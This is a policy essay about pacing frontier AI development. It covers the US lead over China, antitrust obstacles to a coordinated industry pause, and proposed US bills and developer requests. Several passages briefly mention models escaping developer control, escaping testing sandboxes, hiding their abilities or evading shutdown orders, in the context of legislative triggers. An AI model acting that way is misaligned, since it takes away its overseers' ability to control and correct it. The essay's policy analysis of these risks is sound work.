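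Chip controls slow the followers directly. If controls hold them to three-quarters of full speed and the leaders run at half speed, the leaders again gain 12 months. If the leaders stop completely, they gain only eight. The leaders' speed now matters because a gentler slowdown lasts longer, which gives the controls more time to work. If the leaders slow only to three-quarters speed, the followers never catch up.

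This is why Amodei's plan for slowing down came with requests to be tougher on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant *controllable* factor that could let China close the gap. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the American lead, to buy time to manage the risks and to have more leverage in negotiations.

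### How far behind are the followers?

The research group Epoch AI estimates the gap by combining many benchmarks into one index and measuring how long followers take to match the leaders' scores. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had used the same index to find that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about three months on average. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Both are also old for this field, though Parrack still put the American lead in research at a few months in late October 2026.

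These estimates may understate the gap, because followers can train for well-known benchmarks and the index can't include models that companies keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The range matters as much as the average, because if American developers slowed down by seven months when the true gap was four, they would end up three months behind.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" for alignment research. The United States can't gain that much time by slowing down unilaterally if it gives up no more than its lead over China, which is about seven months. It would have to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that an international deal is probably unavoidable.

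Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the American lab could slow to a little over half speed and still keep pace.

If American labs had been researching that much faster for three years, though, the Chinese ones would have fallen about 17 months further behind. They haven't, and copying is probably part of the reason. In a policy paper on the rivalry with China, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, according to The Decoder. It also says that chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres have helped Chinese labs stay close.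 Parrack's figure could also be right for the future even if it was wrong for those three years, since chips matter more to research now that AI does more of it.

There is also the practical difficulty that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stay separate. If five American companies shared their country's ninefold advantage in computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project.

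A much smaller slowdown would barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules campaigners ask for would cost American developers perhaps 1% to 2%, while they have a tenfold advantage in computing power. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation would make America lose to China, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown that delays American developers by months.

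### Is a lost lead gone for good?

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, to argue that falling behind in AI would be far worse than falling behind in missiles during the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never recover.

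This could become true if AI takes over most AI research. It has not been true so far, since Chinese developers have been behind for years but have stayed close. If Brose is right, the United States benefits at present because it is ahead. His argument is a good reason to stop slowing down well before the lead runs out, but a weaker reason never to slow down at all.

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, asks what kind of lead matters. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. Drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains, which a few months' lead on a benchmark doesn't provide. He also points out that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei could reply that he names both dangers, since he says Chinese projects would run the alignment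 risks first. Still, nobody has shown how much military power a lead of a given number of months would provide, and the limit on slowing down depends on that.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

If both countries halved their speed, the followers would never catch up, so Amodei's limit would no longer apply. Each year would add six months of delay. Most people who want a pause have something like this in mind. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which is primarily asking for a treaty that China would also sign.

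Some prominent Chinese experts have backed related ideas. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024 to call for red lines on AI, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both men also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. None of these people or companies can commit the Chinese government, whose commerce ministry reacted badly to Amodei's essay.

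Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The initial pause would have to be short because it would use up some of the US lead. But it might be worth the risk if China is in the second game and races mainly because it expects the United States to.

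American companies have helped create that expectation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promoted the idea of a race with China and argues that it serves their interests. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." A Chinese official who read it could reasonably doubt that American developers would ever stop.

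Measures that extend the American lead may also make a deal harder. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chip controls gain time if China doesn't cooperate and give it something to bargain for. But they also give Chinese leaders reason to believe that America wants a slowdown only on terms that keep America ahead.

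## Can competitors lawfully agree to pause?

Lawyers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might tell them not to sign an agreement to pause, even if the companies had agreed on a trigger, let inspectors into their data centres and no longer worried about China. Antitrust law protects competition between companies. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to produce less AI, and American courts treat an agreement among rivals to produce less as one of the most serious antitrust violations.

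### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would ban most contracts. A factory that promises its goods to one shop, for example, can't sell them to another.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court asks only whether they agreed to do it, not why. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires whoever is suing to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the other side can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Defendants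 usually win rule-of-reason cases, so a lot depends on which test a court applies to a pause.

Either test requires proof of an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to stop work, without any understanding with its rivals, doesn't break section 1.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Customers who win receive three times their loss. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month pause made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers lost $60 million, so the award is $180 million, and any one of the companies that agreed to pause could have to pay all of it.

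A frontier developer could afford that. But Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that the developer's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation and follow-on class actions. A judge could order the companies to drop the agreement, which would end the pause.

### Why a pause looks like a cartel

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits that the NCAA, which runs American college sport, had set on how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that agreements between rivals on prices or output are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". Felstead thinks a court could see a coordinated pause the same way, because the developers would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

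The Court weighed the television plan under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright, because colleges can't play football without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the plan down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also decline to condemn an arrangement outright when they have little experience with its type. The football exception doesn't help AI developers much, since they already sell chatbots without any such agreement. The courts' inexperience might help them more, because a pause that starts when a model fails a safety test is unlike an ordinary cartel.

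Another argument, that a pause on training doesn't limit output because the developers would go on selling their existing models, would probably fail. Customers would say they had lost the better models that competition would have brought, and the government has treated agreements to hold back technology as antitrust violations. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

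### Why safety may not be a defence

A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for their industry. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

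Amodei's argument for pacing sounds much like the engineers' argument, since he thinks competition is pushing developers to go faster than is safe. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A judge might well sympathize with that reply, but courts normally ask whether an agreement is good for competition in the market it affects, and that test doesn't easily account for benefits to people outside the market.

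The developers would do better to argue that the engineers' rule was too broad. It covered simple jobs as well as dangerous ones, whereas a pause could cover only models that had failed a particular test. They could also describe the pause as a safety standard. Companies often agree on standards for things such as wiring and fire doors, and courts usually accept them if neutral experts set them on technical grounds. An agreement not to release models that fail a test sounds like such a standard, while an agreement not to train larger models for six months sounds like a limit on output.

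### Three ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on what the companies promise one another. Felstead examines the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which a failed safety test at one company stops similar work at the others.

Under public pressure, each company could decide on its own to pause. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because there is no agreement. Companies may lawfully watch and react to one another. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that even when a few large companies keep prices high this way, it is "not in itself unlawful". If OpenAI announced a halt and Google then decided to stop too, the same reasoning should protect them both.

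The line is less clear if one company invites the others to join. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking for the same restrictions on rival cinemas, and each letter listed all eight as recipients. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew the plan depended on the others. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so looks more like one of those letters than a decision to stop alone.

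Courts also consider whether a company's behaviour would make sense if its rivals didn't join in. Plaintiffs could easily argue that a pause wouldn't, because the developers said for much of 2026 that slowing down alone would be against their interests.

OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead, which raises a similar difficulty. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But the rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops making a product.

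Felstead finds the version with a shared auditor easier to defend than a contract between rivals, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Separate contracts don't fully protect the companies. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own deal with Apple.

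The riskiest version is a pausing agreement between the developers themselves, which Felstead thinks a court could well condemn outright.

He also points out that a more reliable pause makes a prosecutor's job easier, a problem that better drafting can't remove. A pause works if the companies commit to it, notify one another of failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who hasn't. Those same features prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Price-fixing cartels need them too, because a member that can secretly undercut the others usually will.

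The developers could reduce one part of the antitrust risk by limiting what they reveal to each other. Antitrust lawyers worry when rivals exchange plans, and a company that gives notice that it has paused a model due in March also reveals to its competitors that it had planned a March launch. This is another reason for evaluators to report only whether each company has kept its promise.

### Is the legal risk exaggerated?

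Some lawyers think competitors can lawfully cooperate, at least on safety work in general. Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests, and points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Felstead agrees that most cooperation, such as testing one another's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025.

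Others are more worried. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that even an alliance of AI companies to share security information could violate section 1. That seems too pessimistic about sharing security information, since Congress has already exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law.

None of this shows that a pause is lawful. Unlike companies that share a test, which still compete to build the best model, companies that pause agree not to compete in one respect for a while. Nobody can be certain how a court would rule, and a judge who believed the danger was real might find a way to allow a pause. But a developer would have to sign the agreement before knowing whether it was lawful.

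### Amodei's waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between developers, or at least enabling them. Officials wouldn't need to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, ABC News reported. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working together on safety problems.

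They may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Developers probably don't need permission to compare safety tests, but they might well need it to discuss how fast each of them will train its next model. A waiver for those conversations might not cover a resulting promise to slow down. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress could stop a customer or a state from suing.

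The Trump administration has not been receptive. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from both Congress and regulators, which is more than Amodei asked for in his essay. In business, a moat is whatever keeps new competitors out.

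Critics of the administration were equally harsh about the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed slowdown protects whoever is ahead, and new rules could make it harder for anyone else to catch up. But it's a better argument for strict conditions than for refusing every request. For example, an exemption could allow a pause while keeping price-fixing illegal.

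### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported his proposals.

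The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the petition that employees of several developers signed in July.

The petition is poor evidence of a conspiracy because it asked the government to act. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

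The replies to Amodei are better evidence, but still weak, since neither he nor Altman said how fast any company would move. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a similar case, in which telephone subscribers accused regional companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territory. It held that similar behaviour isn't enough without facts that suggest an agreement. The AI subscribers would also have to show that progress slowed and that this cost them money.

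The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this yet. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking, and these four now have a reason to keep their next statements vague. If they signed an agreement to pause, with a start date and inspectors, the next plaintiffs would have most of what this lawsuit lacks.

### How could a pause be made lawful?

The government could give developers more protection in several ways.

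| Remedy | Who acts | Federal agencies | Customers and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Unlikely to sue if the pause fits the guidelines | Can still sue |
| Advance review of one plan | Justice Department | Unlikely to sue if the answer is favourable | Can still sue |
| Amended research law | Congress | Can sue, but under the rule of reason | Can sue, but for the actual loss only |
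| Approved voluntary agreement | The president | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | Can't sue, except as the law allows | Can't sue |
| Law that orders a pause | Congress | Nothing to sue over | Nothing to sue over |

Guidelines are the quickest to change. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. They included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. A pause by every frontier developer would fall outside both, because its purpose is to leave no rival at work.

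The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way in July. Felstead says several submissions asked for protection for safety work, and he wants the guidelines to explain when a pause would come under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint AI research is good for competition if it is reasonably limited to work such as research and testing. That presumption would help with shared testing, but probably not with an agreement to pause.

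A company can also show the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. In his longer paper, Felstead suggests that developers may not have asked because they feared the department would decline to say, which would draw attention to them without making them any safer. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, so a new administration could take a different view during a pause.

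Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture can limit damages to the actual loss, so the award in the earlier example would be $60 million instead of $180 million. The Act excludes most limits on members' other research, as well as agreements that restrict the sale of their products, so it offers little protection for a pause. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

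A full antitrust exemption has a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for frontier AI. Its May 2025 draft protects companies that exchange "information or assistance" about a risk, but that may not cover a promise to stop training. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence bill.

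The Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as a subject for further work, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a legal defence if they are sued. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for a pause would require no new law, but the president would have to think that a pause helps to defend the country.

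If Congress ordered developers to stop at a set threshold, they would not be conspiring, because each company would be obeying the law. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, and wanted guidance for that reason. A third preferred regulation to any agreement between the companies.

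The Chamber, a business lobby group, doesn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey can't show how widely the profession shares their opinions. Still, it suggests Amodei will struggle to find antitrust lawyers who support his waiver. But the experts' preferred remedy wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing.

### Europe and Britain

American permission wouldn't be enough for companies that sell their models in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement, so public replies to a rival's essay could be riskier in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law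 required.

The EU allows an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Developers could argue that a short pause meets these conditions because they would still compete on price and on their existing models. They would have to judge for themselves whether the pause qualifies, and could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they were wrong.

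British law has much the same ban and the same four conditions, but the regulator has been more flexible about agreements with wide public benefits. Since 2023 it has let companies count a climate agreement's benefits to everyone in Britain, not just their own customers. It hasn't extended this approach to AI. Ministers can also exempt a type of agreement for exceptional reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies. A minister convinced of the danger could do the same for a pause, but the exemption would apply only under British law.

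## What have developers asked of governments, and how have governments responded?

The leading developers published detailed requests to governments in the summer of 2026. They mostly asked for outside tests before a model's release, which can delay a product while the company trains the next one. None of them asked for a law ordering every developer to stop training above a set threshold. If Congress passed such a law, the companies could stop without an antitrust waiver and without having to trust one another.

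### Tests before release

OpenAI asked for the least. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

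A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would have to publish the findings and its response, which might be embarrassing, but ignoring the advice would not be illegal. OpenAI argued that a new institution should gain expertise before it takes on more duties. This is reasonable, because a regulator that can't assess models well would block the wrong ones. But OpenAI also wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and under its plan each company would still decide when to release its models.

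Another part of OpenAI's plan would be more useful for pacing. It calls for certified outside assessors to examine frontier developers periodically, whether or not a release is due, and measure their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Governments would need that information to order a slowdown, though the plan gives them no power to do so.

Amodei asked for a stronger regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside tests found unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

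The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a month. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act if a covered developer skipped its reports, used an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed models that the assessment found to pose a significant catastrophic risk.

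The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already deployed. The agency might also be able to restrict a company's own use of a model, since Anthropic counts internal use as deployment elsewhere in the framework. None of the listed powers would let the agency stop a training run.

Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for each remedy. Anthropic had reason to worry about how officials might use such powers, because it was already in a legal dispute with the Department of War over the military's use of its models.

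Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that AI might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need harsher rules. He didn't propose any, because he thought governments should design policies for the dangers already emerging. The law he asked for therefore didn't include an option to pause, although Anthropic wrote in the same month that the world should have one.

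In July, Hassabis proposed a body that would review models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman and Musk praised the idea, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". An industry-funded body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but the companies it reviewed would be funding it. Like the CAISI tests, its reviews would take place after a model had been trained.

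### Requests to slow development itself

On 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Slowing development covers training as well as release, but Altman and Pachocki didn't explain who would belong to the organisation or how it would make developers comply.

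According to Axios, Altman proposed an American-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, in an earlier *Financial Times* article. The forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. That pressure could work on a country that depends on American AI, but it would be much weaker against China, which trains its own models.

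In the same June essay, Altman and Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. They argued that alignment research needs such a system. That may be true, but the system would also speed up the work that their international organisation might one day have to slow.

The employees' petition of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", is the best-known request of the year. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition.

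The copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Meta was not fully united, though. On the day Zhao's signature became public, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

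The Next Web also reported objections from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the companies' leaders that "They could just stop." Catalini's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the signatories asked for international tools so that nobody would have to slow down alone. Sinofsky's objection applies better to Amodei than to a junior engineer, who can't stop a company by resigning.

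The petition asks for the preparatory work that a later agreement would need, such as methods of verification, and would not give any official a new power. A government could agree to it without committing to a slowdown, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Peter Wildeford told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

On 4 August, Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey announced his support for the employees' petition and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs themselves to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, negotiated jointly and open to third-party checks. The lawmakers wanted the companies to act because AI was moving so quickly,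 although the employees had turned to the government because no company could slow down alone. The lawmakers didn't mean the framework to replace legislation. But a state assembly can't protect the companies from federal antitrust law, and this is the kind of agreement the companies' lawyers would worry about most.

By September OpenAI wanted more from governments than it had in June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and for shared standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that if a developer can't meet the safety bar without slowing capability growth, the safety bar should come first. He didn't propose a level for the bar or name an official who could enforce it. He promised to work on voluntary standards with other labs, with or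 without the government, and to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have written them differently.

### Anthropic's draft bill

By then, Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

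The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model met this test. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

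The Hugging Face break-in shows how high the threshold for restricting a model is. The break-in did far less than $1 billion in damage, so officials who wanted to restrict the models responsible would have had to prove that a much worse incident was about to happen. They might have been able to prove this, but OpenAI would have held the evidence.

The draft would also stop any other agency or official from suspending a model and override some state laws on AI safety. Hashim writes that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting the development of frontier models. If he is right, the company that asked for an option to pause was circulating a bill that would remove one of the few ways to impose one.

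Outside evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned against this kind of "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that governments explore licensing.

Anthropic had also written in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The October draft doesn't seem to meet that condition. The requirement to go to court is less of a reversal, since Anthropic had included it as an option in the framework, but it had also suggested temporary orders or fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent dangers.

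TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. That is plausible, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June at very short notice.

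### The bills in Congress

The main bill before Congress would give the government more power over training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a wider AI law in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

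*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator, which would have to report at least every six months and tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found such a risk. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination (*FRONTIER Act section by section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and a final order later.

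This would give the Secretary the power to stop a training run, which Anthropic's draft does not. But it would be poorly suited to controlling the pace of the whole industry, because the Secretary would have to find that work on a particular model was about to become catastrophic. An official might believe the whole field is moving too fast but be unable to identify any one model as an imminent danger. An order against one developer would also leave its rivals free to overtake it.

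The government would still learn a lot, because large developers would have to report on the risks of their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four types of reportable incident require no harm and that, on its reading, any escape from a testing sandbox would count. It also complains that the government would "see a lot" but could act only on large events.

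A large developer would also need a current disclosure statement on file before it could develop a frontier model. The company would only have to identify itself, its owners and its contacts, and pay a fee, so the requirement would be a licence to train in form only. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the wider June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also override some. Overriding state laws matters for pacing because states may respond faster than Congress if AI becomes more dangerous.

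A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades an order to shut down, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. "Slow" appears to mean throttling an existing model, so a company could comply and still train its next one at full speed.

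The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that appears in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* (2026). The headline doesn't include details of the disagreements, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic found the bill too weak or too strong.

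Amodei seems to want more from Congress than he did in June. In November he presented Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay as early compliance with the law he hopes for, which suggests he now wants it to cover work before release.

### Demands for a halt

Others want governments to go much further. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres, which would slow training indirectly by limiting the supply of computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. If computing power stopped growing, the yearly increase would be only threefold. That is half the usual rate of progress, because there would be one tripling a year instead of two.

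The effect would probably take longer to arrive, because companies could put newer chips into existing buildings or build abroad. Researchers might also find better algorithms more slowly if they had fewer chips for experiments. Still, this limit would be unusually simple to enforce, because officials can see whether someone is building a data centre.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead an agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the size at which Anthropic's proposed rules begin, and GPT-4's training probably used about 20 times the limit. Governments would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The most powerful unmonitored group would need about five years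 to reach the ban's limit.

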